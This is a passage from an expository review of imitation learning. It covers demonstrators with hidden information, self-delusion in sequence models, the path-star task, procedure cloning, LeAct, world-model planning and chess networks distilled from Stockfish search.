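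They also tested a real robot arm with $\pi_0$, a policy already trained on large robot datasets. They trained it further on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position. When they swapped the positions, the policy succeeded in only 20 per cent of trials and often carried out the task originally filmed from that position. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, removed the shortcut and raised the success rate to 75 per cent. Adding artificial images of the original tasks from the other position raised it from 20 to 55 per cent.

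The experiments were small, and Xing and colleagues did not test their remedies on the full collection or determine which shortcuts policies trained on it use. Not knowing the shortcuts limits the remedy of collecting more data, because the collectors have to know which feature to vary.

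## Demonstrators who act on information the imitator lacks

Collectors can vary only what the recording contains, and sometimes it omits the demonstrator's reason for acting. A trader may sell shares because she has read an unpublished report, or a driver may fill up because the radio has announced that a bridge is closed. Such demonstrators look far-sighted to anyone who doesn't know what they knew. The imitator's input lacks the cause of the action, whereas in causal confusion the input usually contains the cause but the imitator relies on the wrong feature.

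Let $c$ stand for the hidden fact, so that the demonstrator's policy is $\pi^\star(a\mid x,c)$ while the imitator receives only $x$. The cloning loss is then lowest at

$$\hat\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,\pi^\star(a\mid x,c)$$

This is the average of the demonstrator's choices over the hidden facts, weighted by how often each occurs.

Suppose a prize is behind the left of two doors with probability 0.7 and behind the other with probability 0.3. The demonstrator knows where it is and wins every time. The imitator learns to open the left door 70 per cent of the time, but its choice has no connection with the prize, so it wins with probability

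$$0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$$

Always opening the left door would win 70 per cent of the time. More recordings would not help, because the imitator already fits them as well as possible without information about the prize's location.

Always taking the most probable action would solve the problem for the doors, but not in general. For example, a commuter has enough petrol to get home unless the bridge is closed, which happens on one day in ten. She hears about closures on the radio and stops for petrol only on those days. If, as before, a stop takes ten minutes and running out takes 300, she loses one minute a day on average. Her imitator stops on a random tenth of days and loses 28 minutes a day. If it always took the most probable action, it would never stop, and would lose 30. It would lose only ten by stopping every day, but nobody does that in the recordings.

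A well-informed demonstrator also has no need to gather information. Suppose that looking through a keyhole reduces the prize by a tenth. A player who doesn't know where the prize is should look first and then open the correct door, gaining nine tenths of the prize. The demonstrator never looks, so the imitator learns not to look either. Weihs and colleagues call the resulting shortfall the imitation gap, as Robert and Qader (2026) recount in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of training methods for language models.

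The demonstrator's extra information does no harm if the imitator can recover it from its own input. Robert and Qader give the example of *Learning by Cheating*, in which one driving program is given the exact layout of the scene and a second program, with only a camera, imitates the first. The camera image shows most of that layout.

### When a choice counts as evidence

A sequence model's own earlier choices are part of its input. In the recordings of the two doors, the demonstrator opens the right-hand door only when the prize is there. A model that fits them therefore learns

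$$P(\text{prize right}\mid\text{opened right})=\frac{0.3\times1}{0.3\times1+0.7\times0}=1$$

This is correct for the demonstrator. But when the model itself opens the right-hand door, which it does 30 per cent of the time, its choice carries no information about where the prize is, so the probability that the prize is there is still 0.3. The model nevertheless predicts a prize with certainty, as if the demonstrator had made the choice.

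Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion. Their own example has two equally likely boxes, one of which contains a frog. They propose that a model should treat its own actions as interventions, marked by $do$ as before. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the model observes afterwards, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

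$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The second omits $P(a\mid\theta)$, the evidence that the demonstrator's choice would have supplied. The model can then learn from the effects of its action, but it does not treat the choice itself as evidence about $\theta$. Its first guess still wins 58 per cent of the time and it still never looks through the keyhole, but the omission matters when the model has further choices to make.

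Ortega and colleagues show this with a slot machine that has five levers. The best lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The demonstrator knows which lever is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator that treats its own pull as the demonstrator's multiplies the odds that the pulled lever is the best, relative to any other lever, by 6. If the pull then pays nothing, the imitator divides those odds by 3. The odds still double, so the imitator becomes more confident in a lever each time that lever pays nothing. After one failed pull, its probability that the lever is the best rises from 20 to 33 per cent, when it should fall to about 8.

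The imitator that made this mistake settled on the wrong lever in two of three sample runs of twenty pulls. In three runs where it treated pulls as interventions, it mostly chose the best lever by the end.

To train a network to make the correct update, Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*:

1. Choose the hidden fact at random and reveal it only to the demonstrator.
2. Let the imitator predict the demonstrator's next action, then sample an action of its own from that prediction.
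3. Carry out the imitator's action and enter it in the imitator's history.
4. Ask the demonstrator what it would have done, and calculate the loss from the probability the imitator gave to that answer.
5. Show the imitator what happened and continue from there.

In the doors example, the imitator might open the right-hand door and find nothing, and the demonstrator would then say "left". From many such cases, the imitator learns that its own choice of door is not evidence of where the prize is. The procedure resembles DAgger but has a different purpose. DAgger matters less as the imitator gets closer to predicting the demonstrator perfectly, but without this training even a perfect predictor would still draw false inferences from its own actions.

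The method needs a demonstrator who knows the hidden fact and is available during training, because recordings alone are not enough. If the imitator opens a different door from the one in the recording, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording may begin with the imitator's choice, but it may come from an episode in which the prize was somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues note that this problem remains even if the data contain every possible sequence, and that a solution would need assumptions about what the hidden facts might be. They describe learning such behaviour from recordings alone as an open problem.

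### Catching up during an episode

An imitator that initially lacks the demonstrator's information may still discover it as it acts. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which a hidden context stays the same throughout an episode, and examines when the imitator eventually does as well as the demonstrator.

Swamy and colleagues ran the five-lever game with many different error rates for the demonstrator and the feedback, with 2,000 pulls per run. An imitator that updated as in on-policy training matched the demonstrator whenever the feedback contained any information. One that updated as in cloning sometimes matched it too, but at other settings it kept pulling its first, randomly chosen lever, which they call *latching*, and was right only a fifth of the time. A slight change in the error rates could turn its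 success into failure. Latching resembles the copycat problem, except that here even a learner that reasons perfectly from the recordings will latch.

Cloning worked over a wider range of settings when the demonstrator made more mistakes, probably because its actions then revealed less about which lever was right. Suppose the feedback is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the demonstrator errs on 5 per cent of pulls, its choice of a lever multiplies the odds that the lever is the right one by 76 and a failure divides them by 19, so a failed pull still multiplies the odds by four. If the demonstrator errs on 30 per cent of pulls, its choice multiplies the odds by only about 9, so a failed pull lowers them.

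Swamy and colleagues also prove a general result about the average loss per step in very long episodes. For an on-policy learner such as DAgger, the loss is at most

$$\mu\,\varepsilon_{\text{late}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{late}}$ is the error that remains late in the episode on histories the imitator has produced itself, and $\mu$ is again the cost of recovering from a mistake. If the history eventually reveals the context and the policy can use it, this error can fall to zero. The corresponding bound for cloning adds up the errors from all steps, including the early ones when the imitator knew least. For some tasks that bound is tight, so the imitator never catches up even though its error on the demonstrator's histories disappears.

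One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, with a target speed known only to the demonstrator. The imitator could see whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Cloned policies did worse when they were given the last five steps of history. DAgger's policies showed no such sharp decline, and they eventually predicted the demonstrator's actions better with the history than without it. The pattern was similar when a simulated four-legged robot learned its target speed only after 200 steps. Each comparison used only four training runs.

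Early losses don't affect the guarantee because they become negligible on average over a long enough episode. The commuter's imitator also discovers the hidden fact when it reaches the closed bridge, but by then it has passed the petrol station. Facts that change during an episode add to the difficulty because an old observation may give little information about the present. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the theory to such cases, with Swamy and colleagues' fixed context as a special case.

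### A scheduler that knew who would call

A demonstrator has foresight in the most literal sense when it knows the future. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, compared demonstrators with and without this knowledge on the task of booking patients into a simulated clinic. About a hundred patients call one after another, and the receptionist must immediately book each with one of four doctors or turn them away. Roughly a quarter of the patients are urgent, and these tend to call late. The penalty for turning away a patient is 200 if they are urgent and 50 otherwise. Booking a patient with a doctor they did not ask for carries a tenth of the penalty for turning that patient away.

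All three kinds of demonstrator were optimisation programs:

- the full-information demonstrator planned with the actual list of future calls
- the deterministic demonstrator planned for a single estimate of those calls
- the two-stage demonstrator sampled 5, 15 or 30 possible futures and chose the booking with the lowest average cost across them.

Gawas and colleagues trained small neural networks to imitate them, using about 400,000 decisions each, and tested the networks on 1,000 new sessions. They also trained networks with DAgger on the same number of simulated sessions.

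| Demonstrator | Imitator's average cost, cloning | Urgent patients turned away, cloning | Imitator's average cost, DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 2,137 | 15.0% | 1,957 |
| Deterministic | 1,962 | 11.4% | 1,943 |
| Two-stage, 5 futures | 1,758 | 7.7% | 1,748 |
| Two-stage, 15 futures | 1,695 | 6.1% | 1,694 |
| Two-stage, 30 futures | 1,679 | 6.0% | 1,674 |

The full-information demonstrator was by far the best scheduler, with an average cost of 1,299, and it turned away only 1.2 per cent of urgent patients. Its imitator was the worst of the five. The two-stage planner with 30 futures had a cost of 1,647, and its imitator came within 2 per cent of that.

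Gawas and colleagues attribute the poor copy to the difference in information. Suppose the appointment book looks the same on two afternoons, but many urgent calls are coming on the first and hardly any on the second. The full-information demonstrator refuses a routine patient on the first afternoon and accepts one on the second. The network receives identical inputs with opposite answers, so it learns a mixture of the two. A two-stage demonstrator has to give one answer for both afternoons, and that answer already allows for the uncertainty. In terms of action-values, the two demonstrators teach

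$$\underbrace{\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,\mathbf 1\big[a=\arg\max_{a'}Q(x,a',c)\big]}_{\text{how often each action is best}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\arg\max_a\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,Q(x,a,c)}_{\text{the best action on average}}$$

In the door example, the first produces an imitator that wins 58 per cent of the time, while the second produces one that always opens the left door and wins 70 per cent of the time.

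DAgger helped the full-information imitator most, reducing its cost by about 8 per cent, because the demonstrator could replan from situations that the imitator's own bookings had caused. The other imitators improved by less than 1 per cent. But even with DAgger, the full-information imitator did worse than any clone of a two-stage planner. Training on the better demonstrations took longer, with nearly 24 hours for 30 futures compared with half an hour for full information. The study covers only one scheduling problem with artificial data, so the size of the gap may differ in other tasks.

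### Writers who know more than the page shows

Writers constantly use facts that the preceding text doesn't contain. A biographer who writes "She was born on 14 March" has looked up the date. If a language model knows nothing about this woman, it minimises the cloning loss by spreading its probability over the days of the year. When it generates text, it picks one of those days and states it as plainly as the biographer, who had no reason to hedge. Dates like this in the training text usually came from someone who knew them, so the model may go on to give her the matching star sign.

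Imitating writers who know things the model doesn't could plausibly lead a language model to fabricate confidently. Ortega and colleagues make the general argument for language models. The hidden variable can be anything the writer knows, feels or intends, and the model should treat tokens it has generated itself as interventions rather than as evidence about that variable. They illustrate the failure with an imagined fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction to tacos, and then offers cheeseburgers again, but they did not test a language model. They expect the effect to be small when the text reveals most of what matters about the hidden variable, and large when the text is ambiguous and the model cannot find out more. A model also can't know in advance which tokens will be its own, so it would have to learn to handle every token both as evidence and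 as an intervention.

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "delusion" in another sense, for any wrong answer that a model is highly confident in, whether or not the model has misread its own output as evidence.

To measure such false inferences directly, researchers would need text with a known hidden variable. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a way to produce it. One language model writes short documents while the experimenters strengthen a concept inside it, switching to a neighbouring concept about every twenty tokens. They can calculate what an ideal reader would infer about the concept and compare this with the internal state of a second model trained on the text. They could also make this comparison on text the second model wrote itself.

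In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a language model imitates a better-informed demonstrator, which was the same model with the correct solution in its prompt. On 100 maths problems, having the solution raised the model's average score from 30 to 98 per cent and shortened its answers from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" fell from 183 per answer to 9.

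Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of these informed answers, all correct, with the solutions removed from its prompt. Its score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, fell from 54.8 to 20.2 per cent. Fine-tuning on 800 correct answers written without the solution left it at 51.0 per cent. The model had copied the manner of someone who already knew the answer and had no need to check it. Kim and colleagues warn that such training may make models give more wrong answers with unwarranted confidence, but they measured accuracy and expressions of doubt, not invented facts.

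On-policy training, in which the informed copy commented token by token on the model's own attempts, still lowered the AIME24 score by about 40 per cent. This is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' guarantee, which applies only when the episode reveals the hidden fact. A model solving a maths problem on its own gets no outside feedback, so it has to find its errors through the kind of checking that this training discourages. The same method had improved results in chemistry, where there were only six types of question. Kim and colleagues suggest that doubt matters less when the test problems closely resemble the training problems.

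Training a model to stop expressing doubt can harm it even when the demonstrator has no extra information. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), largely the same researchers told two models to solve problems without expressing uncertainty, then fine-tuned each on 800 of its own correct answers. Accuracy fell from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent in one model and from 16.7 to 3.3 per cent in the other. In the first experiment, the hidden solution may therefore have caused harm largely by changing how the model reasons.

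The information a demonstrator has also affects how useful its demonstrations are. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which a stronger model taught a weaker one. The weaker model scored 63.0 on a benchmark of exam questions when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when the teacher was given the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher was given hints about the steps instead.

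## Why examples of finished plans may not teach planning

Even when an imitator has all the information the demonstrator had, the recording can lack the demonstrator's reasoning. A courier with ten parcels could deliver them in more than 3.5 million different orders. She might compare a few dozen before setting off, and reject one because it crosses the river at rush hour. A recording of her day shows the order she chose, but not the ones she rejected or how she compared them. Some training data for chess networks includes a value for every alternative move, but ordinary demonstrations include only the choice.

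An imitator may also be able to predict most of a finished plan without planning. Once the courier is in the north of town, her next stop is usually the nearest remaining address. An imitator that learns this rule will predict most of her stops correctly without learning why she began in the north.

### The path-star task

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) illustrates this difficulty with a small puzzle. From a start node, $d$ arms lead outwards and never branch or meet again. Every node has a numeric label. A language model receives the connections in random order, each written from the inner node to the outer one, followed by the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It has to write out the path from start to goal.

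Suppose the start is 12, the goal is 66, and the connections are

$$9\to66,\quad 12\to5,\quad 31\to77,\quad 12\to40,\quad 5\to31,\quad 40\to9$$

The answer is 12, 40, 9, 66. It is easy to find by working backwards, because only 9 leads to 66, only 40 leads to 9, and only 12 leads to 40. But the model has to write the path forwards, so it must choose between 5 and 40 before it has written anything that would help it choose.

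That is the only step that requires look-ahead. Under teacher forcing, the model receives the correct second node, 40, when it predicts the third. It can then find the connection that begins with 40 and copy the other end without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

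The shortcut can make a model look much better than it is. With five arms and answers of five nodes, including the start, a model that guesses the arm and looks up the rest has an average accuracy per node of

$$\frac{1+0.2+1+1+1}{5}=0.84$$

as long as it receives the true earlier nodes. Yet only 20 per cent of its complete paths are correct. The loss is just as misleading. If there are 100 possible labels, a model that considers them all equally likely has a loss of about 4.6 per node. The shortcut reduces this to 0.32, so 93 per cent of the loss disappears before the model has learned anything about reaching the goal.

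All the remaining loss comes from the first choice, and it provides very little guidance. To choose correctly, the model has to chain several lookups, from 66 to 9 to 40. The later nodes of the answer could have helped it learn these intermediate steps, but the shortcut already predicts them perfectly, so they no longer contribute to training. The loss now depends only on the result of the whole chain, and one wrong link usually makes that result useless. With ten candidate operations for each of four links, there are 10,000 possible chains. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that learning time grows exponentially with the number of links. They concede that the path-star task may be easier than the general case, because every link is the same operation and a learner biased towards repeating operations would have far fewer chains to try.

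### Two ways to remove the shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. They generated 200,000 training examples for each shape of graph and generally trained the models until they fitted the examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, all three found the correct path about as often as they would have by picking an arm at random.

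To check for the shortcut, the researchers wrote the first node of a random arm into each model's answer and let the model continue. The models followed that arm to its end at least 95.9 per cent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was graphs with 20 arms, where the models had trouble fitting even the training data.

The first remedy was to reverse the answers, so that the model wrote the path from the goal back to the start and each step became a simple lookup. The second was *teacherless training*, which replaces the correct earlier nodes in the input with identical placeholders, so the model must predict the whole path at once from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large gave the following results.

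| Graph | Ordinary training | Reversed answers | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes per path | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes per path | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes per path | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes per path | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes per path | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

During teacherless training on the graph with five arms, the model became accurate on the later nodes first, which suggests that it learned the backward method without being shown it. To write the first step correctly, it must also have computed the rest of the path internally, which is full look-ahead.

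However, teacherless training was unreliable. The small transformer learned only the easiest graph this way, and Mamba learned none. Reversing the answers worked much better, but someone has to know in advance that the problem is easy in reverse, which is rarely true of planning a delivery route or a novel.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that novels pose a similar problem, since an author may decide on a character's secret before writing the quarrel it explains. A model trained on the finished book can predict the revelation of the secret from the quarrel and the hints that follow it. They conjecture that the model would therefore learn to write arbitrary quarrels and force explanations on them afterwards. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text. The path-star labels are random, so a node's number gives no clue to the goal, whereas the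 opening of a novel usually contains many clues to what kind of story it is.

### Whether the task or the training is at fault

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reports more than 1,300 training runs on the task and disputes that teacher forcing fully explains the failure. In one test, the model had to predict only the first node after the start. With no later nodes to predict, it could not use the shortcut, but it still failed. Bachmann and Nagarajan got the same result with GPT-2 Large, which chose correctly 18.9 per cent of the time when there were five arms. The shortcut therefore hinders learning indirectly, by removing the guidance that the later nodes would otherwise provide, and the models cannot learn the remaining problem from the goal alone.

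Frydenlund then asked why the goal is not enough, and found that part of the difficulty comes from how the puzzle is written. Most language models are *decoder-only*, which means the calculation at each token can use only the tokens before it. If the question comes after the graph, the model has to process the graph without access to the goal. When Frydenlund put the question first and kept each arm's connections together in order, every run succeeded, with up to five arms and ordinary teacher forcing. When the individual connections were shuffled, as in the original task, no decoder-only run succeeded, even with the question first.

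Overfitting also played a part. A random graph almost never occurs twice, so a model can fit its training examples through accidental associations between labels and answers. Frydenlund added a copy of each graph with a different goal, so that only the goal could explain the different answers. Some models that read the entire graph in both directions before answering could then learn the shuffled task with teacher forcing. They succeeded in 27 per cent of runs with three arms, or 45 per cent when a second extra copy was added, but in none with five arms.

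The best results came from an *encoder-only* model, which learns to fill in hidden nodes at any position in the path. A larger version succeeded in at least 91 per cent of runs for every number of arms tested. Its training often hides the node just before the one it has to predict, which removes the shortcut. This success is therefore partly consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation.

Frydenlund also proved that a decoder-only transformer can represent a solution to the shuffled task, so it fails because it doesn't learn that solution. Frydenlund attributes the failure to combining teacher forcing with a model that reads only forwards, and expects the same problem in other tasks where a graph has to be rebuilt from shuffled connections, but doubts that it extends much further. This is not settled, because there were only 11 runs per setting and the encoder-only model's advantage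 is unexplained.

When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a model the correct first node, it completed paths of up to 40 nodes almost perfectly, and after a wrong one it followed the wrong arm just as well. The model therefore fails because it never learned to choose the first node, not because its errors compound. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) accepts the original diagnosis but adds exposure bias to it, saying that a mistake on the first node can set off a cascade of errors. The experiments do not show such a cascade.

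### Recording the search as well as the choice

Reversing the path helps because the answer then includes the working. For demonstrators that are programs, it is possible to record the working directly. In *procedure cloning*, which Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, the experimenter saves the program's intermediate results $z_0,\dots,z_L$ along with the state $x$ and the action $a$. The imitator learns to predict all of them in order, by minimising

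$$-\log p(z_0\mid x)-\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log p(z_\ell\mid z_0,\dots,z_{\ell-1},x)-\log p(a\mid z_0,\dots,z_L,x)$$

Without the intermediate results, only the last term would remain, and it would be the ordinary cloning loss. In use, the imitator receives only the state. It generates the intermediate results itself, one step at a time, and then an action based on them.

In the maze experiment, the demonstrator used breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from the start, recording the move that led to each new cell, until it reaches the goal. It then traces the route back to find the best first move. The intermediate results were maps of how far the search had got. On mazes with new layouts, the procedure-cloned imitator navigated with 100 per cent accuracy, while an ordinary clone scored 0 per cent.

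The advantage was smaller in a simulated robot task with a hand-written script as the demonstrator and images as input. Procedure cloning scored 83.9 per cent and the best earlier method 78.2 per cent. In a third set of tasks, the demonstrator played games using Monte Carlo tree search, which needs a simulator to try out sequences of moves. The imitator learned from the search's path in games without randomness, then coped with random and harder versions in which the search itself played poorly even with a simulator.

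Other researchers had already trained networks to predict such intermediate results as an extra task alongside the action. Yang and colleagues' method makes the action depend on those results, as the demonstrator's action did. The maze imitator works out where moves lead before it chooses one, although its training, like other cloning, ignored the consequences of its actions. Such training can therefore teach a kind of planning if the data include the demonstrator's planning. Most recordings of human behaviour do not include it, and people may not be able to supply it later. A courier who explains her route in the evening, for example, may not remember why she rejected other routes.

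### Reconstructing reasons from actions

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, try to recover useful reasoning when the demonstrator has left only actions. Their main demonstrators are programs that compute near-optimal strategies for poker and similar games. These programs give a probability for each action, such as folding or calling, but no explanation. The imitator is Qwen3-8B, a medium-sized language model, and training proceeds in rounds:

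1. Show the imitator a situation and a rough description of the demonstrator's strategy, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and have it write eight explanations of why that strategy is right.
2. Measure how much each explanation increases the probability that the imitator gives to the demonstrator's actions.
3. Keep the two explanations that help most, and discard any that do not help.
4. Train the imitator to write these explanations from the situation alone, followed by the demonstrator's exact probabilities. Also train it to write better explanations when it is given the strategy.

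The score in the second step, for an explanation $z$, is

$$\Delta(z)=\log p(a\mid x,z)-\log p(a\mid x)$$

The second term is an average over explanations that the imitator writes without any information about the demonstrator's choice. If the imitator normally gives the correct action a probability of 0.2 and an explanation raises it to 0.6, the score is $\ln 3\approx1.1$. An explanation that lowers the probability to 0.1 scores −0.7 and is discarded, even if it sounds sensible.

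Choosing explanations at random instead gave worse results in one of the poker games. But a high-scoring explanation may still not describe how the demonstrator reached its decision. A poker solver adjusts a large table of numbers over many simulated games, and its calculations may have nothing in common with the imitator's sentences about weak hands. The method also relies on more than the demonstrator's actions. The untrained imitator was too poor at these games to produce useful explanations, so Yang, Shi and colleagues first trained it on examples written by a stronger language model.

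They compared LeAct with direct cloning, which learns the demonstrator's probabilities without any explanation. They also compared it with *expert iteration*, in which the imitator reasons without seeing the demonstrator's choice and then trains on the attempts that came closest to that choice. The table shows results on situations missing from the training data. In the first column, the test games used card ranks that were not in the training games. Flop Hold'em is a much larger poker game, with about a billion possible situations. The third test used 20 block-stacking tasks that none of the demonstrators, which were language models, had fully solved.

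| | Poker with new card ranks: divergence from demonstrator | Flop Hold'em: divergence from demonstrator | Stacking: share of cubes placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the main training | 2.462 | 0.0321 | 48.2% |
| Direct cloning | 2.110 | 0.0145 | 39.8% |
| Expert iteration | 2.071 | 0.0053 | 43.6% |
| LeAct | 0.716 | 0.0019 | 57.8% |

LeAct came closest to the demonstrator in both poker tests, and it was the only method that improved on the starting model in the stacking tasks. But its score with new card ranks is still poor compared with its divergence of 0.037 when training covered the whole game, and Yang, Shi and colleagues do not claim clean transfer.

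Direct cloning did well enough in the smallest poker game, which has 4,032 situations, because the imitator could memorise the right strategy for each one. It stalled in a version with about 80,000 situations. In matches of Flop Hold'em, LeAct beat direct cloning by an average of 0.060 big blinds a hand, with a standard error of 0.013 (a big blind is a standard compulsory bet). Direct cloning came out 0.041 ahead of expert iteration, with a standard error of 0.031, so writing out reasoning before acting is not always an advantage.

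Some of LeAct's other successes depend on counting the best of several attempts. In the poker games, the researchers identified the best attempt by comparing each one with the demonstrator's strategy, which a player in a real game could not do. On stacking tasks that the demonstrations did cover, LeAct made the least progress of all the methods in a single attempt, and made the most only when the best of several attempts was counted.

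### Many tasks in one world

Even if a demonstration records all of the demonstrator's reasoning, that reasoning covers only the task being demonstrated. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) compares imitation with planning on many tasks in the same environment, such as a kitchen where a robot might have to move any object to any place. An imitator needs demonstrations of each task, but a planner can use one world model for all of them.

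In their system, a vision-language model proposes a movement, and a world model generates a video of the likely result. The vision-language model checks the video for problems, such as a can about to hit the rim of a basket, and corrects the movement. The system then compares the predicted results of several similar movements and carries out the best. Unlike SAILOR, which searches for small random changes to a cloned policy's proposal, this system can plan movements far from those a policy would propose.

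The researchers compared their system's success rates with those of $\pi_{0.5}$, a large robot policy trained by imitation, and those of a version of their system that acts without predicting the results.

| | Two familiar tasks in sequence | New positions of objects | New tasks, simulated | New tasks, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 9.6% | 1.7% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Without predictions | 42.0% | 37.7% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
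| Full system | 72.0% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 65.0% |

When two familiar tasks followed each other, the imitators often completed the first and then stopped moving, because no demonstration showed how to get from the end of one task to the start of the next. When objects had moved, the imitators often reached for the old positions. The version without predictions did much better than the imitators, so much of the improvement came from the vision-language model's general knowledge. The difference between the last two rows is a fairer measure of what look-ahead added.

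Zhang, Huang and Du also prove a theorem about this advantage. Suppose $m$ tasks share the same $S$ states, $A$ actions, horizon $H$ and rules for how actions change the state. Only the rewards differ, and each step's reward is between 0 and 1. Each learner gets $n$ training episodes and decides beforehand how to divide them among the tasks. The imitator observes the demonstrator's actions but no rewards. The planner sees no demonstrations and explores for itself, but it can calculate the reward of any plan for any task.

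Leaving out constants and logarithms, the planner can keep its loss on every task below

$$\min\Big\{H,\ \sqrt{\frac{H^5S^2A}{n}}\Big\}$$

while for any imitator there is a set of tasks on which its average loss is at least

$$\min\Big\{H,\ \frac{HSm}{n}\Big\}$$

The number of tasks appears only in the second bound. The planner can learn about the shared world from every step it takes in any task, but each demonstration provides information about only one task, so each task has only about $n/m$ useful episodes.

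This does not mean that planning always wins. As $n$ grows, the imitator's bound falls in proportion to $1/n$ and the planner's only to $1/\sqrt n$. To guarantee a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, the planner needs fewer episodes once

$$m\gtrsim\frac{H^4SA}{\varepsilon}$$

With ten steps, 20 states, four actions and an allowed loss of 1, this comes to 800,000 tasks. The planner's guarantee then requires about 160 million episodes, whereas an imitator needs at least 200 per task in the worst case. For a single task, Rajaraman and colleagues' guarantee for plain cloning would require only about 2,000 episodes. These figures ignore constants, and the planner's bound may be very pessimistic. Zhang, Huang and Du believe planning works better for their robots, because the workspace is simple and people can ask for an endless variety of jobs. They do not calculate this, and their robot experiments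 cover 15 tasks.

Zhang, Huang and Du point out that knowing how the world works would not help an imitator catch up in the example behind their lower bound. In that example, every episode stays in the state where it began, so there is nothing to learn about the effects of actions. The learner gets a reward of 1 for each step on which it takes the correct action. That action is chosen at random for each state in each task, so an imitator that starts in a state missing from the task's demonstrations can only guess.

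The planner succeeds in this example because it can calculate the reward for each action. If it had to learn every task's rewards separately from experience, the same lower bound would apply to it. The theorem therefore measures how much it helps to be able to judge success on a new task, which the vision-language model does in the robot system.

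## Chess networks trained to copy the results of search

In chess, researchers can compare an imitator with the planner it copied. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, chooses a move by searching through continuations and evaluating the positions they lead to. It can label any position with the result of its search, so demonstrations are easy to produce. It can also play against a network trained on those labels, which shows how much of Stockfish's foresight the network has learned.

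### ChessBench

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a dataset called ChessBench from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Stockfish evaluated every legal move in about 530 million positions, spending 50 milliseconds on each move, which would have kept a single machine busy for 24 years. The result was 15.3 billion values. Stockfish measures an advantage $c$ in hundredths of a pawn, and a standard formula converts this into a win percentage:

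$$\text{win percentage}=\frac{100}{1+\exp(-0.00368\,c)}$$

An advantage of one pawn gives 59 per cent, and an advantage of three pawns gives 75.

The researchers trained transformers on three different targets:

- **Action values.** The network receives a position and a move, and predicts the win percentage after that move. To play, it evaluates every legal move and takes the best.
- **State values.** The network predicts the win percentage of a position. To play, the program works out the position after each legal move and takes the one that is worst for the opponent.
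- **Best move.** The network receives a position and predicts the move that Stockfish rated highest. To play, it takes the move to which it gives the highest probability.

Training is behavioural cloning only when the target is the best move. The other targets provide values, which behavioural cloning does not. A network trained on values also compares the available moves before choosing one, but it searches only one move deep and relies on its learned estimates for everything further ahead.

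The largest network had 270 million parameters and learned action values. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, in which every move of the solution had to be right, while Stockfish solved 99.8 per cent with the settings it had used for labelling. In a tournament between programs, the network reached an Elo rating of 2299 and Stockfish 2711. Elo ratings predict scores, and a gap of 412 points means that the network could expect to take

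$$\frac{1}{1+10^{412/400}}\approx 9\%$$

of the points against its source. Memory cannot explain the network's success, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions occurred in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether a still larger network would close the remaining gap.

A smaller network, with 9 million parameters, also played Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start. Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was 2054 in ordinary chess but 1539 in this variant. The pieces move as usual, so a search program could still calculate from the new positions. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the network's lower rating to distribution shift.

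### How much is lost by copying only the best move

The paper compares the targets by training three networks of 9 million parameters on the same million games. The clone did worst, but the networks had unequal amounts of training data. Each position yields one best move and about thirty action values, so the action-value network had 1.6 billion examples and the other two had about 55 million each. An appendix repeats the comparison with 40 million examples for every network. The ratings below are relative to the clone's.

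| Target | Puzzles solved, same games | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move (cloning) | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

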